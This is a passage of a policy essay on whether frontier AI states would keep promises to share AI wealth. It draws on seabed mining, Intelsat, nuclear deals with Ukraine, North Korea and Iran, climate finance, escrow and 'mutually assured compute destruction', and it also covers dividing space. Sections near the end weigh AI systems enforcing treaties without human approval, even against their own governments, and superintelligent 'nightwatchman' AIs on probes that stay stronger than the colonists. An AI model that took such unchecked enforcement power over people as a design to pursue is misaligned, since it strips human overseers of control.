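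The amounts look small. The study for Greenpeace, which opposes the industry, found that six mines operating in the early 2030s would bring governments almost nothing. According to the Authority's earlier policy brief, many countries would receive very little at first. The drafts are therefore weak evidence of what states would accept if the sums were large.

The United States never joined the convention, and it has begun a process to license mining on its own, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). If American companies mine under those licences, the Authority may have no way to collect a royalty. A formula for AI wealth would likewise have little to divide if the states with the most profitable companies stayed outside it.

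The convention contains one promise that closely resembles a national share. Under Article 82, a coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles out must pay a percentage of the value of production, starting at 1% in the sixth year and rising to 7% by the twelfth. The Authority distributes the money to members, with preference for the least developed and landlocked. Coastal states accepted this duty as part of a bargain that recognised their rights over the outer shelf. They offered a percentage of future wealth, fixed in advance, in exchange for other countries' consent, much as a state at the AI frontier might. No member has yet paid anything under Article 82.

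### How Intelsat shared ownership

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States chose to build a global satellite network with partners in the early 1960s, when it could have built one alone. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It expected the telephone company AT&T to serve mainly the profitable routes between America and Europe if left to itself. The United States also needed foreign governments to permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

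Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements between the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested in proportion to their expected use of the system and voted in the same proportion. A country that expected to account for 2% of the traffic would put up 2% of the capital, cast 2% of the votes and earn 2% of the return.

There was no satellite traffic to measure, so the negotiators estimated it from international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 60% of the votes. New members could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

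A majority was not enough for fourteen kinds of important decision, which needed another 12.5% of the votes. The United States could get that only with some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

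Intelsat's definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, reduced American control. Each member's share of the investment still depended on how much it used the satellites, but no country could cast more than 40% of the votes. COMSAT, an American company, had to give up managing the system by 1979. Members could also set up separate regional networks, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

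American negotiators had expected this. Everyone thought the US technological lead would shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. The United States controlled the early decisions, including the type of satellite, and signed the agreements only two years after Congress authorised the project. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same trade.

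### Why countries without satellites joined

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but found that they lacked the technology. Joining Intelsat gave them satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could also win contracts if they offered competitive prices and quality. The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, did not appear until 1971 and stayed small.

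Developing countries benefited mainly from Intelsat's coverage and prices. Intelsat could not charge some members more than others, so when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too, regardless of how many shares they held. This suggests that a pricing rule can sometimes do more for a poor country than a slightly larger share. But rich members eventually lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

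Chad could get a stake in Intelsat only by investing, and the stake would be small because Chad had few calls. MacAskill's draft treaty is modeled on Intelsat, but its offer of free equity is a large departure from that model.

### Whether contributors' votes decide the formula

| Institution | Basis for shares | Who holds the votes | Has it divided real money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Mainly economic size | Members, roughly in proportion to quotas | Yes, $650bn in 2021 alone |
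| Seabed Authority | Population and low income, in draft | Members, one each in the Assembly | No |
| Intelsat | Use of the satellites | Members, mainly in proportion to use | Yes, as returns on investment |

Rules based on size or use seem to prevail where the largest contributors have the most votes. But three institutions are not enough evidence that the votes are the cause, because powerful states also bargain over the voting rules. The United States, for example, kept the UN out of the Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

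The seabed drafts fit the pattern less well than they appear to in the table. The Authority's five largest contributors are guaranteed seats on the Finance Committee, which decides substantive matters by consensus, so they could have stopped work on formulas that favoured poor countries, but they didn't. Perhaps they saw little to lose, since the minerals belong to no state and the revenue does not yet exist. AI profits, by contrast, would come from companies that a frontier state can tax, and its voters would probably see a payment to Nigeria as made with their own money.

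Elsewhere, contributors have accepted need-based rules for money that was actually distributed. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, gets much of its money from rich donors, who also hold much of the voting power. It has distributed tens of billions of dollars using a formula that multiplies a country's population by the cube of its policy rating and slightly favors lower-income countries. EU governments, including net contributors, also agree unanimously on budgets that direct extra money to poorer regions.

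However, donors decide every three years how much to give the World Bank's fund, and EU governments renegotiate their budget about every seven years. Both groups accept a generous way of dividing the total because they control its size. A promised share of AI wealth would require a frontier state to give up that control. Coastal states gave it up in Article 82, but they did so in 1982, before any of them knew what the outer shelf would be worth.

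## Whether the promise would be kept

In 1982, coastal states promised a percentage of their revenue from the outer continental shelf, and none has paid any of it yet. A frontier state that promised a share of AI wealth would also owe little at first. The large payments would come due later, when the state might be strong enough to refuse them and the recipients might have no cooperation left to withhold.

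### When the payer gains by stopping

Suppose the United States owes Brazil $10 billion a year, and Brazil's cooperation is worth $15 billion a year to the United States. If Washington stops paying, it saves the $10 billion but loses Brazil's cooperation from next year onwards. The decision depends partly on how much Washington cares about later years. Let d be the value today of a dollar next year, say 0.9. If S is the yearly payment and V the yearly value of the cooperation, paying indefinitely is worth (V − S) ÷ (1 − d). Stopping is worth V, because Washington gets one last year of cooperation for free. It therefore does better by paying as long as:

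S ≤ d × V

Here d × V is $13.5 billion, so the United States keeps paying.

But advanced AI could make Brazil's help unnecessary. American systems might become able to trace smuggled chips without inspectors in Brazil, or the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage. If there is a 40% chance each year that Brazil's help becomes unnecessary, the most Washington would willingly pay falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × $15 billion, or $8.1 billion. Washington would therefore stop paying at once, while Brazil's help was still useful. If Brazil's government foresaw this, it would not admit the inspectors.

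A percentage makes the problem worse. If AI profits rose tenfold, Brazil's payment would rise to $100 billion a year, while its inspections might be worth no more than before. Brazil can't protect itself by demanding a larger percentage either, since that would give the United States more to gain by defaulting.

The calculation leaves out how other countries would react. If a hundred of them stopped cooperating when Brazil's payments stopped, the defaulting state would lose far more. But as Forethought notes, reputational damage and sanctions matter little to a state that can dominate the others by breaking its promise.

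### When the recipient cheats

A recipient could also take the money and break the rules. Paying yearly limits the damage. If Brazil cheated and inspectors took three years to notice, the United States would lose three years of payments, or $30 billion, on top of any harm the cheating did.

Large data centres are the easiest places to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify limits on AI work there within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme combines special-purpose monitoring hardware with a shared data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check computations without exposing secrets.

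*Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips under Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of winning below 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader objects that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because signing the agreement would slow the Americans down.

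In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gives a better reason for confidence. He argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could probably get there in months. Anyone who greatly fears secret projects should therefore fear an open race even more.

If Brazil cheated, it would probably do so by letting its customs officers ignore smuggled chips, which is hard to tell apart from poor enforcement. A payer that wanted to save money could call either a violation, so someone other than the payer has to judge whether the recipient has complied.

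### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine had more success getting paid for these than for its smaller tactical warheads, which it sent to Russia in 1992. In 1993 it also asked for compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads, but Russia would not supply reactor fuel for weapons it already had. An American official suggested that Russia cancel some of Ukraine's gas debt instead, since Russia was unlikely to collect it (Pifer 2016, *The Trilateral Process*).

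Negotiators agreed that in return for the strategic warheads, Russia would supply Ukraine with reactor fuel containing as much uranium, in diluted form, as the warheads held, minus the cost of converting it. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $60 million from an existing uranium contract to help cover the costs and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling its weapons.

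Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014) reports that this part of the bargain went fairly smoothly and that the last warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996.

Ukraine also wanted protection, so in the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994) the United States, Britain and Russia reaffirmed that they would respect its independence and existing borders. American officials had deliberately kept the promise weak. Pifer explains that Secretary of State James Baker accepted it only because it repeated commitments the United States had already made. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's consent, so officials wrote "assurances" instead of "guarantees".

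The United States and Britain had promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council only if an attack or threat involved nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. Some people still expected more, and the Carnegie Endowment (2002) described the assurances as meaning that the United States would "be there" if Russia tried to bully Ukraine. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the agreement in 2009. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

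A binding treaty might not have stopped Russia. Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that Russia and Ukraine had ratified a friendship treaty by 1998 that confirmed Ukraine's territory, and Russia broke that too. Ukraine would also have had difficulty keeping the Soviet warheads, which had short shelf lives, because it could not refurbish them or make the tritium gas they needed. Brookings concludes that Ukraine could have kept a small number for a time, at enormous cost. The fuel and the dismantling money were therefore a good price for weapons that were losing their value. But other governments may draw a harsher lesson. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a sense in Ukraine that the country gave up its weapons too easily, and counts further nuclear proliferation among the risks.

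### North Korea's reactors and fuel oil

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and later dismantle the reactor and other plants at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

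The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, with inspectors present. Most of the oil arrived, though often late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped delivering the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The consortium abandoned the reactors.

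Both sides had broken or delayed their promises, and each could blame the other. Defenders of the deal can fairly say that it stopped North Korea from making plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years at modest cost, while critics can say that North Korea took the oil and pursued a bomb by another route. Both accounts support paying in instalments, because when the deal failed, the United States had lost some oil but had not yet handed over two working reactors.

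### Iran and the American withdrawal

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, took roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) out of use, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

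In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany still supported the deal, but their companies left Iran because they did not want to lose access to American customers and banks. Iran's oil exports collapsed. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

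The Iran nuclear deal protected the countries offering sanctions relief much better than it protected Iran. Any of them could bring back UN sanctions if it thought Iran was cheating, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. If they broke the deal, Iran could only stop complying. That gave Iran some leverage, because it had stored its centrifuges and kept its engineers, but it could not recover its lost trade. A country that had never built frontier AI would have less leverage in a similar deal, because it would have less to resume.

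President Obama did not submit the nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it. Iran therefore knew of this risk when it accepted the deal.

### The $100 billion climate pledge

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries set a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They met the goal two years late, at least on paper. The OECD counted $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022.

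It is less clear what counted towards the pledge. It covered public and private money, and most of the public money was loans. In 2015 the OECD estimated that climate finance averaged $57 billion a year in 2013 and 2014. India's finance ministry replied that the only hard number available was $2.2 billion.

The pledge also set no amount for each country to contribute, so no single government was clearly responsible for the shortfall. Developing countries had little to withhold in response, because they would have suffered from the warming themselves if they had stopped cutting their emissions.

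### Separating bad terms from bad faith

A failure of design is one the same governments could have avoided by writing a better agreement. A failure of will happens because a government no longer wants to comply, and it would have happened under almost any terms. Most of these records include both kinds of failure.

| Promise | What better terms might have fixed | What they probably could not fix |
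|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security | No penalty for an attacker, no duty on others to help | Russia's readiness to break even a ratified treaty |
| North Korea's reactors and oil | Oil money that depended on Congress, slow construction | North Korea's desire for a bomb, American distrust |
| Iran's sanctions relief | No compensation if the United States withdrew | A new president who opposed the deal |
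| Climate finance | No amount per country, no agreed way of counting | Reluctance of voters to send money abroad |

The terms a government chooses can also show how committed it is. The United States gave Ukraine weak assurances because it did not want to risk a war with Russia over Ukraine, and it made no treaty with Iran because the Senate would have rejected one. If a frontier state offered a share of AI wealth but refused to name the amount, ratify the agreement or deposit any money, other governments could reasonably doubt that it meant to pay.

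The exchange of fuel for warheads had neither problem. Each side knew exactly what it owed and could see the other delivering, and Russia wanted the warheads more than the uranium it supplied. An AI agreement could be written to have the first two features, but no wording can ensure that a frontier state will keep wanting what the recipient provides.

### Paying in step or in advance

Instalments are the simplest remedy. The United States could pay Brazil every three months, after inspectors had confirmed compliance, so neither side would ever have given much more than it had received. This suits a promise like Ukraine's, because a country can hand over 200 warheads at a time until none remain. Restraint on AI has no such end point. Most of the wealth may come after the years when restraint was most valuable, and small payments in 2030 can't guarantee a large one in 2045.

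The payer could instead hand over assets at the start, or place them in escrow, an account that a neutral party controls. Forethought points out that escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. Company shares partly solve this problem, because a share held today is a claim on profits in 2045. But the safety of shares in an American company depends on American law. The US government could freeze them, tax the dividends or transfer the company's business to another firm. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which few Russian officials seem to have expected.

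A deposit of gold or foreign bonds in a third country would be safer, but it would have to be very large. Suppose the United States no longer gained anything from Brazil's cooperation but still owed Brazil $10 billion a year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, all the future payments would be worth $100 billion today. The United States would lose less by forfeiting any smaller deposit than by continuing to pay. If profits, and with them the payments, might grow tenfold, the deposit would need to be $1 trillion. A deposit big enough to guarantee the promise is therefore nearly the same as paying it all in advance, before the AI wealth meant to fund it exists.

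A smaller deposit could still help. One worth two years of payments would discourage a default over a passing quarrel and give Brazil time to adjust if the payments stopped. The neutral party would have to release the deposit gradually, since a recipient that got it all at once would have less reason to keep complying.

### Keeping both sides able to retaliate

The two frontier states could do without a deposit if each remained strong enough to punish the other. In Forethought's version, they agree to grow in proportion, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This can last if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

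AI threatens the second condition most. A state might secretly build what it needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival would discover the violation too late to respond. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a related danger by limiting their defences against nuclear missiles, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Balanced growth does little for Brazil or Chad, which could not retaliate against the United States in any case. They would benefit only if one frontier state were willing to punish the other for cheating them.

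### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to preserve the balance by making each power's new data centres easy for its rival to destroy. The scenario, as hardlyworking1 quotes it in *Executive summary*, puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, the countries where each would find it hardest to keep its rival out. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's machines, and China would destroy them first to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen to America's machines in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working.

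The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It addresses a danger that the plan creates by halting the riskiest research while letting countries keep building chips, which would make a race that restarted later go much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase made AI's self-improvement about five times faster, an explosive advance that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

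Davidson doubts the threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days. By then the violator could have finished, or copied its best models elsewhere. It might also have disabled the code system and sent troops to defend its data centres.

His main worry is that the victim would not want to carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters countries from launching nuclear attacks would here deter the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the economy.

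China would also end up further behind the United States. In Plan A, it has more than half as much computing power by 2040. After the destruction, each country would rely on chips it had kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

Kokotajlo replies that the destruction is meant to bring heavy losses on the government that carries it out. If it didn't, governments would threaten it over tariffs, whereas a government facing conquest would accept enormous losses to prevent it. He concedes that other countries might hold back if an American project looked probably but not certainly safe. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several more years to prepare.

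That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a last resort. But a critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also trigger the destruction just to weaken its rival.

Even if the threat prevented a race, it could not enforce payments to other countries. No government would wreck its own economy because a payment to Brazil was late. Mongolia and Canada would be in a stronger position than Brazil because the machines would be on their soil. Kokotajlo calls this a large concession to the hosts and suggests that they might even own some of the data centres. If a host could switch off a few data centres in response to a missed payment, it would have a threat it might actually use. But hosting gives a country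 this leverage only while the owners can't easily move elsewhere, and few countries could be hosts.

### Enforcement by AI systems

Davidson's remedy is to let reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without anyone's approval. Forethought considers a broader version, in which governments authorise AI systems to enforce the terms, even against the government that built them. Such a system could impose small penalties for small violations, and could damage its own country's assets if that country defaulted.

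An automated system might calculate AI profits, tax them and pay Brazil its share. But Brazil would have to know that the system had no hidden override, and inspecting it would be at least as hard as inspecting a data centre. The United States would still control the police, the banks and the electricity supply. Defaulting would take more effort than cancelling a payment. That extra effort may stop a president acting on impulse, but probably not a determined government.

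The two powers could instead build a joint force, run by AI and strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have ruled everyone else. Forethought thinks AI might remove this danger if both sides could design the system's motives together and verify them. Nobody can do that reliably today, and an agreement signed in the next few years would have to work before anyone could.

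### Expiry dates and narrower promises

Governments could also promise less. A deal could cover only the next 20 years, with new talks before it ends. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. Past experience also favours shorter deals. The two START treaties on nuclear arms lasted about three decades between them, and the Iran deal barely lasted two years, as Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A*.

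An expiry date would leave the hardest bargaining until countries know more about who is ahead in AI. If the United States were far ahead by then, it would offer Brazil much less, and Brazil would have lost the benefit of agreeing while the future was uncertain. In a deal between the two frontier states, each would also race to be stronger when talks resumed, which could destroy the deal before it expired.

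Another way to promise less is to limit the share to certain resources, such as profits from selling access to AI models, and leave out military uses and anything in space. A smaller promise costs less to keep, but companies could move their earnings into the excluded categories. If most of the new wealth came from those categories, the recipients would have a secure claim to very little.

### Whether the wealthy would keep each other honest

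Payments can continue even when the recipients have nothing to offer. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) observe that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labour it does not value highly, especially the elderly. They attribute this to the payers enforcing the arrangement on one another. If one rich citizen evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make the evader pay, so each keeps contributing.

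The same could happen among states. If the United States, China and Europe all paid into a common fund, each might penalise any other that stopped paying, even if no recipient could. With only two payers this would be fragile, because they could agree to stop together.

Trammell and Ho leave open how far people should rely on such an arrangement, but they understand why someone might want a stronger guarantee. A shock could upset it, or the wealthy could renegotiate among themselves without consulting the recipients. The comparison with pensions is also weaker abroad than at home, because elderly Americans vote and most younger Americans expect to be old one day, while people in Chad can't vote in American elections and few Americans expect to be in their position.

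Trammell and Ho's stronger guarantee is to give recipients control over the capital that produces the income. A voting share gives its owner more control than a promised payment does, and a device that can switch off a machine gives still more, because its holder can halt production as striking workers can. They present such kill switches as an extreme illustration and acknowledge immense risks if governments handled them badly. The risk is greater between states, since a country able to shut down part of a frontier state's economy has received a share of power as well as benefits. A more secure share may therefore be more dangerous for the frontier state to grant.

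### What happens to the shares when the deal ends

Limits on AI will probably not last forever, so an agreement has to settle what countries keep when the limits end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed past agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early.

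Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave sooner with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

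Finke's proposal deals with the limits, so the payments would need their own rules. If Brazil's share stopped when the limits were relaxed, Brazil would have a reason to oppose relaxing them even after AI had become safe, and the United States would have a reason to declare AI safe too soon. Brazil's payments would also end just as the largest profits became possible.

A better rule would let countries earn their shares gradually, as employees earn a pension. Suppose Brazil earned a permanent claim to a twentieth of its half percent of profits for every year it complied. If the limits ended after five years, it would keep an eighth of a percent, worth $2.5 billion a year if annual profits were $2 trillion. While the limits lasted, it could receive the full half percent.

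| What happens | Recipient's restraint | Share already earned |
|---|---|---|
| Members relax the limits because AI is safe enough | Ends where the limits do | Continues |
| The term expires without renewal | Ends | Continues |
| The recipient leaves | Ends after notice | Paused while it does what the deal forbids |
| The recipient cheats | Continues | Paused once an independent body confirms it |
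| The payer leaves | Ends at once | Continues |

Pausing a country's earned share when it leaves the agreement is harsh, but otherwise the country could collect for 20 years and then use the income to build what it had promised not to build.

The notice period should also differ between the two sides. Four months might be enough for a frontier state to respond to a new rival, but Brazil could not replace $10 billion in its budget that quickly, let alone build an AI industry. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice. An AI agreement could free the United States from its limits after four months while requiring it to pay the full share for two years, a total of $20 billion.

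Members may also dispute whether a country has left lawfully. Finke notes that many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. In an AI agreement, the outcome of such a dispute would determine who owed whom billions of dollars, so the members would need to name a judge before signing. If the United States left and ignored the ruling, Brazil could collect only from assets already beyond American control.

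## Whether shares should go to governments and last forever

Even if the United States paid Brazil every dollar it owed, most Brazilians might see none of the money. A treaty is a deal between governments, so the obvious recipient is the Brazilian treasury. The government is also the one that admits the inspectors and tells customs officers to look for smuggled chips. But the moral arguments for sharing are mostly about people. If being born in a poor country is bad luck that deserves compensation, that compensation is owed to the people born there.

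### Paying governments or paying people

Whether shares go to governments matters most in large autocracies. If frontier states divided $1 trillion a year among countries by population, each country would receive about $120 a person. A dictator ruling 100 million people would get $12 billion a year, however he treated them, and could spend it on the secret police. Oil money has sometimes supported autocrats in the same way. Equatorial Guinea began producing large amounts of oil in the 1990s under a president who had seized power in 1979, and most of its people stayed poor. Foreign income can also make a ruler more secure, because a government that doesn't need taxes has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

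The payer could instead send the $120 straight to each person's phone or bank account. In Plan A, the American government pays adults abroad roughly this way. A dictator could still effectively take the money by raising taxes or cutting services by the same amount. He would probably also control the records of who lives in the country.

Paying citizens directly also makes the deal harder to enforce. If the dictator lets smuggled chips through, the payer can respond only by cutting off 100 million people who had no say in it. An elected government would then face angry voters, but a dictator might not care. Cutting off payments could still put pressure on a dictator, because people may riot when they lose a benefit. In 1977, riots forced Egypt's government to restore bread subsidies within days of cutting them.

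Splitting the payment between a government and its people would solve part of the problem. Under the two-part rule described earlier, the government could receive the state's minimum acceptable share, which is the price of its cooperation, and the people could receive the rest. In the earlier example, Nigeria's government would get $200 million a year and Nigerians would get $23.4 billion, or about $96 each. The government would need slightly more than its minimum to prefer signing. A dictator might demand much more, because people with their own income are harder to control.

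Elected governments could also fairly object to the split. A new hospital may be worth more to a town than $96 for each resident, and Brazil's parliament has a better right to make that choice than the US Treasury. The payer could send the whole share to governments that hold free elections, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify, and the United States would be tempted to judge its allies leniently. A fixed split for every state is cruder, but it is harder to abuse because nobody has to make that judgment.

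### Why some writers would divide space as well

Even if a treaty shared AI profits perfectly, one country could still end up in control of almost everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company able to grab unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one. That country or company could keep paying Brazil half a percent of its profits on Earth while it outgrew everyone else.

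The United States is best placed to do this. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether Washington could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking satellites, or by striking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson think these possibilities could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens.

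Existing law offers little support for such a bargain. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon or the planets, so a deal that made a tenth of the solar system Chinese territory would contradict it. As Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains, the Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for an international regime to share the Moon's resources among all countries, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

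Smith (2026) reports in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* that on 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that space is "the province of all humans" and is open to a permanent American presence. Scott Pace, a senior space official in Trump's first term, told Smith that the quoted phrase, which may sound like a promise to share, does not make space a commons in the legal sense. The UN's committee on outer space is discussing who may use space resources. Ünüvar (2026) notes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the committee scheduled the first of six extra meetings for 24 September.

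### What AI 2040 proposes

The AI Futures Project proposes the most ambitious scheme, a plan for governing space that it calls speculative. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement to Plan A. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the team left them out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions for galaxies.

Critics who have read the epilogue and supplement describe a system in which people receive claims on space resources and can then sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. One version would set aside 10% of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. Another would release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. A short list of rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply everywhere.

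By one rough estimate, spacecraft could eventually reach the equivalent of 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or about 2.4 for each of today's 8.3 billion people if divided equally. Nobody can send a probe to another galaxy today, but a government that expects superintelligence within a few years has some reason to care who would own these galaxies, because it may expect superintelligence to design the spacecraft needed to reach them.

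### Whether an autocracy should own part of space

If states divided space by population, China, with 17% of the world's people, would get about 3.4 billion galaxies. One critic of Plan A objected in 2026 that such a deal could give a dictator arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. The dictator might do little harm, but if he did a lot, other countries would have already promised not to interfere, and stronger enforcement of the deal would make that promise harder to break.

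Plan A's defenders can point out that a state would receive its part of space only if it respected the universal rights. But "no torture" is hard to define for minds unlike ours, and the supplement acknowledges that even a superintelligence might need time to work out the exact limits. A population could also lose its freedom without any torture, for example if believers told their AI assistants to keep them and their children faithful to a doctrine.

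Someone would also have to enforce these rights across vast distances. News of a crime in another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, so punishment afterwards would be useless. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea the supplement mentions in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that stayed stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founded. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise let them govern themselves.

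This would prevent the worst outcomes, but not ordinary tyranny. A dictator who only denied his subjects freedom would break none of the three rules, and the property rule would protect his galaxies from anyone who wanted to free the people there. The nightwatchman would also need to watch every large factory, and a flaw in its design could endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

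Giving the claims to individuals is a more promising reply. Each Chinese citizen, rather than the Chinese government, would own 2.4 galaxies. The government could pressure people into handing over their claims, just as it could tax a cash payment. But people who emigrated could take their claims with them, so the government would lose resources whenever it drove people away.

That makes the right to leave especially important, and writing it into a treaty isn't enough. People also need transport, somewhere that will admit them, and enough outside information to know they might want to go. A government can cut off all of these without formally banning departure. The nightwatchman could enforce a right to leave, but only with a longer code and more surveillance than Forethought wants.

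The objection should be weighed against what could happen without a deal. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and the winner takes everything. On average, racing would give its government 20% of space, slightly more than the 17% it would get from a division by population. But racing leaves an 80% chance that it gets nothing, while the deal makes it certain that some people live under its rule. Someone who thinks any permanent autocracy is a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the race, but someone more afraid of a single autocracy ruling everywhere should prefer the deal. Forethought leans towards the deal, because even two rival systems allow people to compare them and perhaps to move. A democracy that won the race could also become autocratic once its government no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers.

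### Claims that people can sell

An equal division may not stay equal if people can sell their claims. The estimate of 20 billion galaxies comes with a guess that an average galaxy would sell for between $250 and $25,000 in today's money. At $250, a person who sold their 2.4 galaxies would receive $600, and a buyer with $100 billion could acquire 400 million galaxies, or 2% of the total. At $25,000, the seller would receive $60,000 and the same buyer could afford only 4 million. At that price, all the galaxies together would cost about $500 trillion, roughly the value of everything people own today, so the rich could not buy most of them.

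How unequally space was owned would therefore depend on how cheaply most people sold their claims. Russia is a bad precedent. In the 1990s its government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Forethought recounts that most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. A critic of Plan A's epilogue argues that the claims to space it describes have the same design and would probably have the same result.

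The comparison is fair but not exact. Americans in Plan A receive a very large yearly dividend, so few would have to sell their shares to buy food. People in poor countries would receive much less and would be more tempted to sell. Like the Russians, people everywhere would also struggle to judge what their shares were worth, since nobody has experience valuing a galaxy.

The critic also thinks that inequality would matter more in space than it does on Earth, where a second mansion adds little to a rich person's life. If people can live for as long as they have energy to run their minds and bodies, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The person with one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, so it is hard to call this poverty, but the gap would be permanent and would depend on who happened to be rich when AI arrived.

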